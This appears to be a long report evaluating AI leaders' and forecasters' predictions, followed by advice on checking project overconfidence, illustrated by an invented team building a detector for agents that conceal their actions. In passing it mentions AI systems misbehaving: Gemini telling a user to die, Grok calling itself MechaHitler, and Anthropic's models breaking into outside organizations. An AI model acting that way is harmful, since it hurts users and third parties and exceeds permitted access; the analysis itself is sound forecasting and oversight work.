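| Capability | OpenAI | October 2025 | OpenAI will have an automated research intern by September 2026. | OpenAI announced one on 6 September 2026. | Came true by its own measurements |
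| Capability | OpenAI | 2025 | AI will be capable of very small discoveries in 2026. | AI systems proved dozens of new theorems. | Came true |
| Adoption | Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. | No Tesla did so by then. | Missed |
| Adoption | Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020. | Tesla had none that year. | Missed |
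| Adoption | Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. | Coding agents sold well, but personal assistants didn't catch on. | Cannot be scored |
| Adoption | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | April 2025 | AI will write most of the code for Meta's AI work within 12 to 18 months. | Only Meta can measure this. | Cannot be scored from outside |
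| General AI | Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. | AI beat most people at some tasks but failed at others. | Missed |
| General AI | Elon Musk, xAI | 2025 | Digital superintelligence will arrive in 2025 or, "for sure", in 2026. | It had not arrived by late November 2026. | Open, probably a miss |
| General AI | Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. | The deadline has not passed. | Open |
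| Safety | OpenAI | July 2023 | OpenAI aims to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. | OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. | Open, probably a miss |
| Safety | Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2026 | He is "very confident" that the industry can develop AI safely. | He gave no deadline and no definition of failure. | Cannot be scored |

Six of the twelve forecasts have been settled, four as misses and two as successes. Three of the misses are Musk's, so without him the record would be one miss and two successes. OpenAI itself judged one of the successes. A Brier score requires numerical probabilities, which the speakers didn't give, and there are far too few settled forecasts for a score to be useful.

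### AI-written code and the research intern

Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code by September 2025. He added that it "may" be writing essentially all of it by about March 2026, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*.

He didn't make clear whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was far off. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft's chief executive had put the AI-written share of his company's code at about 30% the previous April. It also reported that a study in Science found AI was writing about 29% of the Python functions examined from the United States.

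If he meant Anthropic's code, he was much closer. In January the company told Fortune that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of its code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have said 90% or more, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative, because it can't trace everything Claude wrote and because other software generated some of the rest.

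On the most generous reading, Amodei may have been only a few months late. On the stricter measure, Anthropic might still not have reached 90% eight months after his deadline. Taylor and the Ledger rightly call the forecast a miss, but someone who had expected the share to stay in single digits would have been much further off.

Even if the forecast had come true, it would have been easy to misread, because AI writing 90% of the code does not mean that 90% of the engineers leave. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's employees reported working only 20% to 40% faster when AI was probably writing most of the company's committed code. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

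OpenAI's forecast of an AI research intern had a clearer deadline. Altman set it in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI declared the goal met "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

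Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal of building such an intern, defined it, took the measurements and published its own assessment. OpenAI's figures are mixed. Its research staff were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, and the definition allows for direction, so OpenAI probably met the goal as it had written it. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks, though he is not a neutral judge.

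OpenAI's other capability forecast, that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, was if anything too modest. By that summer, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) described a flurry of news about "dozens of esoteric theorems falling to AI". In November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which would be a major discovery if the proof holds up.

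### Robotaxis and AI agents

Musk's self-driving forecasts were wrong by years. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016 he promised a self-driving trip from Los Angeles to New York, and in 2019 he promised a million robotaxis. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, in Austin, with a small fleet and an employee in each car.

Several misses in a row, about the same product and in the same direction, are much stronger evidence of overconfidence than a single one, because Musk could have learned from each missed deadline when setting the next. This is another example of the planning fallacy. A car that drives well on most days may still be years from driving without supervision, because it also has to handle rare situations, and the remaining ones get harder to find and fix.

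Zuckerberg has been more willing to admit a mistake. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported in July 2026 that he had told Meta employees AI agents were advancing more slowly than expected. This suggests he had been too optimistic, but it also shows that he changed his mind and said so to people whose work depended on it. His forecast about code could still be right, because agents could fall short of his hopes and yet write most of the code Meta's AI teams need.

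The Ledger scores Altman's forecast about agents joining the workforce as a miss. That is too harsh, because he wrote only that we "may see" it, and "materially" has no agreed threshold. Altman and his critics can both cite evidence from 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) says that agents meant as personal assistants struggled to get widespread use that year. But it also quotes a September 2025 report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was already earning over $500 million a year.

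### Dates for general AI

Most of the dates leaders have given for general AI have not yet arrived. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* collected several forecasts from early 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was "probably a handful of years away". Amodei was "relatively confident" that within two or three years models would gradually become better than people at almost everything. Altman reportedly told Donald Trump that the industry would deliver AGI during his new term, which ends in January 2029. Axios suggests that a few years is convenient because it is close enough to tantalize people but far enough away that most will have forgotten the promise by then.

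Leaders may disagree about whether their forecasts of AGI have come true. Many chief executives have suggested that AGI is already here, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. A company's forecast is hard to prove wrong if the company can declare success under its own definition of AGI.

Musk defined the superintelligence he predicted as "smarter than any human at anything". In 2025 he said that if it didn't happen that year, it would happen "next year for sure", the same words he had used when he predicted a million robotaxis.

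Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" is the most useful open forecast because the company described what it meant. The system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on its own for days or weeks. In late 2025 Redwood Research turned this into a test, which the forecast fails if AI obviously can't do virtually all AI research and development without human help by the start of July 2027, or automate most other remote work. The post's author put the chance of success at about 6%. He assumed that Anthropic meant roughly 50%, since the company had said only that it "expected" powerful AI by then.

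On those figures, failure would be weak evidence against Anthropic's 50%, because it is only about 1.9 times as likely under the sceptic's 6%. Success would be about 8 times as likely under Anthropic's figure, so it would be strong evidence that the sceptic had been overconfident.

The sceptic's case already looks weaker. He relied partly on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. The trend he used had the time horizon reaching 16 hours by the end of 2026, but by June METR had already estimated that one of Anthropic's models had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

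He also worked out which intermediate steps would have to happen for Anthropic to be right. For example, its research engineers would have to be working 1.8 times as fast by March 2026. In a poll of 130 of its research staff that month, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and people's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable, but the poll isn't evidence that the company was behind schedule.

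### How outside forecasters did

If outsiders make the same errors as leaders, running a company probably isn't the cause. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with what happened by the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
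| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did fairly well on benchmarks, with errors in both directions, but underestimated revenue by almost half, even though half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains most of it, because the companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's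 revenue then tripled in the year to August 2026. So adoption can also be faster than forecast, at least for software that people can start using the same day.

In 2026 outsiders mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In a survey that spring, its experts and its superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

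Planned Obsolescence's January forecast of AI's time horizon already looked clearly too conservative by early March. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a similar underestimate. Its author had expected AI to handle easy-to-check programming tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but he now thinks the figure is around twenty times.

All these people were watching the same few models, so their errors are closer to a single error than to several independent ones. But the errors show that independent experts with no company to run can also be wrong, and that a leader who sounds extravagant to them isn't necessarily wrong.

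Carlini's readers were also overprecise, since at least half of their 90% ranges for the programming-contest question must miss. Carlini wrote in February 2025, before any answers could be graded, so nobody yet knows what share of the ranges will miss across all 30 questions. At the time, he thought OpenAI's o3 model probably already beat more than 90% of contestants.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group's Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median was 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* is therefore subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

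In early 2026, the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They gave each numerical prediction a pace score, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score rose to only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. However, OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

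The 65% is an average by category, which the authors used because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the predictions individually would have given 75%. Like OpenAI, the authors graded themselves, but they published every numerical prediction with its result, so other people can check the grading.

Some of the results soon changed. The graders had put the leading company's valuation at 44% of the predicted pace, but one of them said in a later exchange at Second Thoughts that it was now about on trend. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

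In November the group reacted much more strongly to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has made AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which would put the real world five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even in the boldest version of their model. All of them now think AI able to replace every human researcher at an AI company will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

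Within a year, the same scenario had looked first about a third too fast and then slightly too slow. The two judgements rest on different measures, and the second depends on a rough estimate. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and it is guessing how much of that speed-up is due to AI.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asks why forecasters needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. It's a fair question, and this is probably the best example of leaders being right when careful outsiders doubted them. But the outsiders had good reason to want confirmation, since the companies profit from being believed.

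Kokotajlo's record also suggests that forecasts get worse the further ahead they are made. In 2021 he described what he expected to happen each year up to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of his predictions and finds 19 completely correct. One of the nine predictions for 2022 was completely wrong, compared with five of the sixteen for 2024.

### Why so few safety claims can be scored

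The size of leaders' errors therefore varies with the type of claim. Amodei's forecast about code at his own company, where engineers could see the trend every day, may have been only months too early. Musk's forecasts about cars that had to work on public roads were years too early. Most forecasts of when general AI will arrive can't be judged yet. For claims about safety, it is usually impossible to tell whether leaders were wrong.

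Taylor's collection includes about 70 forecasts that people made in 2025 about later years. A few concern whether humans will keep control of AI. Gordon Worley, for instance, gave a 70% chance that people would not solve the problem of steering AI within five years. The collection quotes several heads of major AI companies on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but it has no forecasts from them about human control. It is a convenience sample, so they may have made such forecasts elsewhere.

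One reason is that researchers can't measure the outcome. As a reader commented under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, "'aligned' is a claim, not a measurement." One prediction in AI 2027 was nearly checkable. It said AI products would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's Grok began calling itself MechaHitler. But the scenario had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and users had partly provoked Grok, so even the scenario's authors couldn't say whether their prediction had failed.

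Forecasts about danger can be easier to score than forecasts about safety. Epoch AI's forecasters gave a 30% chance that during 2025 OpenAI would move from a medium to a high rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons. Many of the forecasters doubted that a model could give much help to people without expertise. OpenAI did raise the rating, and everyone can agree that it did. But OpenAI was again assessing its own models, and a single event given a 30% chance doesn't show that the forecasters were overconfident.

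In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. It said success would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. Safety claims from leading AI companies rarely include both a deadline and a test. OpenAI set up a team for the work under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to products.

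OpenAI's deadline is July 2027. Ten months before it, the company wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself while remaining aligned, and that it couldn't assume safety work would keep pace. Meeting the goal now looks unlikely. A miss wouldn't by itself prove that OpenAI had been overconfident, because the company had called the goal incredibly ambitious and said it might not succeed, though it never said how likely it thought success was.

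## Checking one's own project for overconfidence

Outsiders can't score OpenAI's alignment goal, but a project leader can write down her own estimates and check them while she still has time to change course. If she instead trusts her sense of how the work is going, she could be badly wrong, even if she does the work herself.

### Why the feeling of progress is a poor guide

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized METR trial with 16 software developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with the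 Claude models of early 2025.

The table converts the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

The developers mistakenly believed that AI had made them faster, even though they had done the tasks themselves. This is an easy mistake to make because nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so there is no direct comparison. Similarly, the leader of a safety project can see how many experiments her team has run, but not how much progress it would have made with a different approach.

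The trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general. It was small, it covered mature projects with strict quality standards, and its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower. METR (2026) began a second study with newer tools in August 2025. The ten developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

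METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of which tasks would benefit most. But they couldn't tell from feeling faster whether they really were, since that feeling was probably wrong in early 2025 and probably right a year later.

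### Reference class forecasting

A leader can judge her schedule by how similar projects went rather than by her own impression. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps for doing this. The leader finds a group of similar past projects, works out how widely their results varied, and places her own project within that range.

In this invented example, a team at an AI company expects to need six months to develop a method for detecting when an AI agent conceals what it is doing. The leader finds ten comparable projects and divides the time each one took by its first estimate, getting 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.5. The median is 1.6, which gives 9.6 months for her project. Eight of the ten finished within 2.2 times their estimates, which gives 13.2 months. If the company wants to release an agent that depends on the method, it should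 plan around the later date, because it has only about an even chance of meeting the earlier one.

Even allowing 13.2 months gives her slightly less than an 80% chance of finishing on time. If her project is another of the same kind, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to eleventh by overrun, so it has an 8 in 11 chance, or 73%, of finishing by then. She may also have missed projects that never finished. If she missed two, only eight of the twelve projects would have met the 13.2-month date, and she would have to allow 21 months to get a date that ten of them would have met.

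Ten projects is also a small sample. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) say in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* that 20 to 30 are typically enough to start with. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls finding projects with valid data the hardest and slowest part of the method. If an AI company revised its schedules without keeping the first versions, its records would show all its past projects finishing roughly on time, even those that missed their original deadlines.

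There is good evidence that planners need this kind of correction. Flyvbjerg reports average cost overruns of 44.7% for rail projects and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over 70 years, and none of the several hundred forecasts he reviewed had used a reference class. He also describes new college students who expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group, who were first asked to state their own entrance scores and their peers', rated themselves 20% lower. Their ratings were still too high, but answering the question first had removed a good part of the error. Flyvbjerg isn't a neutral judge of the method, since the British government adopted it in 2004 on the basis of a study he co-wrote.

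The Edinburgh tram shows how planners can use the method and still end up with the number they wanted. Under official guidance, they were supposed to raise their cost estimate by a percentage that depended on the type of project. The starting figure for light rail was 66%, but the planners put the tram in a group that started at 44%, based on data from three road projects. They then cut the 44% to 24%, citing progress in managing 237 identified risks. Finally, they dropped the adjustment and relied on their own analysis, which gave a 90% chance that costs would rise by no more than 15%. Past rail projects suggested that they needed an allowance of about 70% to be 90% sure of covering the cost. The tram cost 52% more than planned, after adjusting for inflation.

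Flyvbjerg and Budzier say that the planners' approach was much like that of similar projects at the time, so the team was not unusually careless. Each change had a reason, and the leader of the detection project could find reasons too. She might exclude the three slowest projects because one lost its lead researcher, one ran short of computing power and one changed its goal. The median would then fall to 8.4 months, and every remaining project would have finished within 11.4. But her own lead researcher could leave as well. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that such adjustments can bring the bias back unless there is strong evidence for them. She can guard against this by choosing the projects before she looks at their overruns.

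### The premortem

A leader can get a realistic date from a reference class, but to find out what to change, she can run a premortem, which Klein (2007) describes in *Performing a Project Premortem*. Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, including any that would normally seem impolite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons have been recorded. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

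The leader of the detection project asks her team to imagine that 14 months have passed and the method has failed. The table lists four of the possible reasons for the failure and what she does about them.

| Reason for the failure | Change to the plan |
| --- | --- |
| The detector worked on the current model but not on its successor. | The team tries it on a second model in month 2 instead of month 5. |
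| The team wrote its own test cases, and the detector only learned to recognize those. | Another group writes 50 cases for the final test and keeps them secret. |
| A product launch took the team's computing time. | The company reserves the time before work starts. |
| The company had announced a date for the agent, so it released it without the method. | The company announces no date until the detector has passed the final test. |

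Suppose these changes add a month of work, bringing the plan to seven months. Even if the leader feels she has dealt with the risks, she should still allow at least 13.2 months, because the ten earlier teams presumably knew about some of their risks too. Multiplying the new estimate by 2.2 gives 15.4 months, which may be too cautious if the earlier projects were late because they had left out precautions like these.

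The premortem works partly by making it acceptable to criticize the plan. Klein describes a project to provide software for planning military air campaigns. A man who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting said in the premortem that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. McDermott (2023) recalls a workshop where Klein asked for comments on the agenda and nobody spoke, although she had noticed some oddities in it.

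Klein also writes that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. That overstates his source, a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the study gave about 30% more reasons, but that the study didn't assess how good the reasons were.

Later experiments are more encouraging, though most are small. Collins describes one by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown. The premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) also found a drop in confidence among students judging a cybersecurity plan, and groups did no better than individuals. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident, and neither experiment compared their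 confidence with how a real plan turned out.

Gallop and Bischoff's study is more relevant because it looked at the quality of the risks people found. Teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers assessed a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges, who didn't know which method each team had used, found that the premortem teams had identified more risks that were both creative and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at finding the serious problems that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on.

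In *Improving Planning*, a 2017 master's thesis by Peabody, teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises, and took no longer, when they used a premortem, which means imagining that a plan has already failed and explaining why. In a second experiment, the premortem produced no more reasons or solutions than asking people for the worst case. A team may therefore benefit from any serious search for failures, not only a premortem. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, recommends the technique after reviewing 39 real premortems at one site, though contractors who already used it may have been inclined to like it.

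The exercise can also make a leader overconfident. In the lockdown experiment, confidence rose most in the premortem group once people had thought of solutions, even though they hadn't carried any out. The leader of the detection project should therefore check a month later that the company has reserved the computing time.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017) worry that the results of a premortem in government may leak or that participants will use it to water down a plan. They have therefore held theirs quietly and kept no written record. That probably helps people speak freely, but nobody can later check whether the plan changed. A company could record the possible reasons for failure and the changes to the plan, but not who suggested them.

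### Considering the opposite

A leader can also question a single conclusion on her own. Suppose in month 3 the detector catches 46 of 50 concealed actions in the team's own test. She asks what she would have thought if it had caught only 20. If she would have blamed badly written test cases, she should examine the cases just as carefully now. She then writes down two ways her conclusion could be false and re-estimates the detector's chance of success.

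*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this strategy on people judging new evidence about social issues and people checking their impressions of someone's personality. Asking them to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One reason may be that people usually think they are already being fair, whereas considering the opposite gives them something specific to do.

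Trying to think of many ways things could have gone differently can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker had students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't know the result were asked how likely one side was to win, and their average answer was 48%. Others learned who had won and were asked what chance they would have given that side beforehand. Those who answered straight away said 58% on average. Those who first listed two ways the war could have gone differently said 54%, which was not reliably different, and those who had to list ten said 68%. Sanna and colleagues think the students found listing ten so hard that they concluded there weren't many alternatives.

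The students were judging the past, so this is only indirect evidence about forecasts. Still, a leader who struggles to think of a tenth objection to her plan shouldn't take that as proof that the plan is sound. A premortem may avoid this problem because each person needs to think of only a few reasons. If the leader works alone, she may unintentionally pick two objections she can easily answer, so she would do better to ask a colleague who disagrees with her for them.

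### A scored log of predictions

A leader needs many predictions to find out whether her confidence is generally too high. She writes each one down with a probability, a date and a clear test. For example, she might give an 80% chance that, by the end of month 3, the detector will catch at least 35 of 50 actions by a second model. When the date arrives, someone else decides whether the prediction came true. Every few months she calculates her Brier score and checks her calibration.

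Practice of this kind can improve calibration. When psychologists gave people feedback after sessions of 200 questions, almost all the improvement came after the first session. But Moore and Healy's students improved little at estimating their own scores over 18 quizzes, and a project produces far fewer results than a psychology experiment. The leader can partly make up for this by making small predictions whose outcomes she will know within weeks. These are better practice than a single forecast about superintelligence, though good calibration about next month's tests doesn't show that she is well calibrated about catastrophe.

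A leader can easily improve her Brier score by accident. The overconfident chief executive in the earlier example scored 0.33 on her ten claims. If she had also logged ten near-certainties at 99%, and all had come true, her score would have fallen to 0.17 without any improvement in her judgement. She should therefore score the important predictions separately, and preferably let someone else choose them. She can also make a prediction come true by lowering the standard for it. A team that expects to finish by June can do so by skipping the hardest tests, unless the log defines "finished".

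### Stopping conditions written in advance

A leader who has seen a bad result can usually think of a reason to carry on, so it helps to decide beforehand how she would respond to one. In MIRI's dialogue about the drone company, Coral says that a written plan should help a founder see which beliefs to test first, which results should cause alarm and when the company is falling behind what it needs to survive. Coral expects the plan to change, but because it is written down, the founder has to change it openly when one of her beliefs turns out to be false.

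A useful stopping condition specifies a result, a date, an action and a person who can enforce it. The leader of the detection project might write that the company will not release the agent if the detector catches fewer than 45 of the 50 secret cases in the final test, and that the head of another department will make the decision. She might add that if the detector isn't ready after 13.2 months, the company will review whether the approach can work before spending more on it.

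The support for stopping conditions comes from reasoning and from cases like NASA's turbine blades, where officials set the limit after they had seen the cracks. It doesn't come from experiments on project leaders. A company can also write down a condition and later remove it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. But people could see that Anthropic had removed it, which would have been harder if the company had kept its intention private.

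A team can also get past a stopping condition by repeating the test. Suppose the detector catches 80% of concealed actions on average. It has about a 5% chance of passing by catching 45 or more out of 50. If the team makes small changes that don't help and tries again with new cases, the chance that it passes at least once in five attempts is about 22%. The team may honestly believe that the last change fixed the problem. The condition should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a higher score on later ones.

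A leader who promises to stop her project under a very unlikely condition, such as her agent taking control of the company's computers, has committed herself to very little. She can check by writing down the probability that each condition will be met. If all the probabilities are close to zero, either she is very sure of the project or she has chosen conditions too extreme to constrain her.

### A dated list of exceptions

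In ideal-plus-corrections reasoning, a leader assumes that everything will work as it should apart from some known problems. None of these procedures directly tests for this, but a simple record might. At the start of the project, she lists and dates the known exceptions to the plan. Whenever the team learns of another, it records the exception, the date and how the team found out. Each month she counts how many the team found by looking, as when a reviewer searches for faults, and how many came as a surprise, because something broke or an outsider complained.

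If a leader's initial picture of the project was roughly right, surprises should become rarer as the team fixes what it finds. A steady flow of surprises means the picture is wrong, and she should then rebuild the plan from what the team has shown to work instead of adding more corrections. This test follows from the argument about the should-universe, and nobody has validated it on real projects.

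Suppose one project has 40 unknown problems, each with a 10% chance of being discovered in any given month, and another has 400, each with a 1% chance. Both leaders should expect four surprises in the first month, and both could think they were dealing with a few minor exceptions. By the twelfth month, the first leader should expect about one surprise a month and the second between three and four. Counts this small vary a lot by chance, so it would take most of a year of keeping the list to tell the two projects apart.

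The leader can learn more quickly by having two people search for problems independently. Suppose the first finds 12 and the second finds 10, 4 of which the first also found. The second person found a third of the first person's 12, so she probably found about a third of all the problems. That suggests a total of about 30, of which the two have found 18 and missed about 12. The real total is probably higher, because both are likely to notice the obvious problems and overlook the same obscure ones.

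Vague entries can make a list of known exceptions useless. If the list includes "the model may behave unexpectedly", the team can treat almost anything as a known exception. A leader can also go a month without finding problems because nobody looked for them. Anthropic, for example, didn't know for months that its models had broken into outside organizations.

Anthropic's discovery is also hard to classify, because the company found the break-ins by looking for them, but only after OpenAI's accident. A strict leader would count anything that had already done harm as a surprise, however the team found it. She should also allow for new kinds of work, since a team that starts testing its model in unfamiliar conditions will have more surprises for a while, even if its general understanding is sound.

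### Whether knowing about biases helps

A leader who has read about these errors may still need the paperwork to avoid them. Flyvbjerg, drawing on Kahneman and Tversky, says that errors of judgement remain compelling even to people who fully understand them. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people decided whether a city had been negligent in not preparing for a flood. Among those who knew that the flood had happened, 57% said yes, compared with 56% of those who were also instructed to avoid hindsight bias.

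Training can reduce bias more than a warning can, and in some experiments a single session has made people less likely to look only for evidence that supports their views. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) divides most remedies for bias into those that change the thinker, such as training, and those that change the environment, such as redesigning how an organization makes decisions. Considering the opposite is a way to change the thinker. Stopping conditions are mostly a change to the environment, because they can still work when the leader feels certain, if someone else can enforce them.

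Knowing about a bias is most useful when it leads to a definite change, as when Yudkowsky raised the standard an idea had to meet before he relied on it. It can also give a leader false comfort. If the leader of the detection project remembers the planning fallacy and adds two months to her six-month estimate, she may feel she has corrected for it, but only three of the ten comparable projects finished within eight months. Kahneman's textbook team included one of the world's leading experts on the subject and heard a realistic forecast from Fox, but apparently had not agreed on what forecast would make it stop.

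## Judging overconfidence in others

A board member, funder, employee or regulator usually has to judge a leader who has no scored log of predictions or won't share one. Finance researchers have the same problem with the chief executives of large companies, and some have tried to get around it by looking at what executives do with their own money.

### Executives who hold on to their stock options

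A stock option gives an executive the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, usually for up to ten years. A chief executive with many options already depends on the company for her salary and reputation, and she can't sell the options or bet against the shares. Once the share price is well above the fixed price, a cautious person would use the options, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. An executive who waits until the final year to use them is betting that the company will keep doing well.

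In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) treated this waiting as a sign of overconfidence, by which they mean overestimation. They expected overconfidence to distort how much a company invests. In an invented example, investing *x* million dollars brings back 20√*x* million. Profit is highest when the company invests 100 million, because beyond that each extra dollar brings back less than a dollar. An executive who overrates the returns by 25% would invest about 156 million, reducing the company's profit from 100 million to 94 million.

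An overconfident executive will invest too much only if the company has the cash. If she has to sell new shares, she will think investors are offering too little for them, and she may pass up good investments. Spending should therefore follow cash flow more closely under overconfident executives. Malmendier and Tate found this pattern in 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994, most clearly at those that depended on selling shares.

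*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) reports that the executives who waited also had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition, which would raise a 10% chance to about 15%. Investors reacted less favorably to their deals. The buyer's shares lost 0.9% relative to the market over the three days around an announcement, compared with 0.12% when other executives made the acquisition.

As a second measure, Malmendier and Tate counted how often five business publications had described each executive as confident or optimistic, and how often as cautious, reliable, practical or similar. Executives with more "confident" or "optimistic" descriptions than cautious ones had about 1.8 times the odds of making their first acquisition. The researchers counted only articles published by the end of the year before that acquisition, since a big deal can change how journalists describe someone.

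Overconfidence may also help a company. *Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015), a later review, cites two studies that link overconfidence with better innovation, especially in competitive and innovative industries. A funder might therefore want an overconfident leader, even if the public has good reason not to.

### Rival explanations

Executives who keep their options probably aren't acting on good news about the company that investors lack, because on average waiting earned them no more than using the options a year earlier and investing in the wider stock market would have. They might like risk, but that wouldn't explain why investors reacted so badly to their acquisitions. Forgetfulness is also unlikely, since more than two thirds of them had made other trades in their own portfolios in the previous two years.

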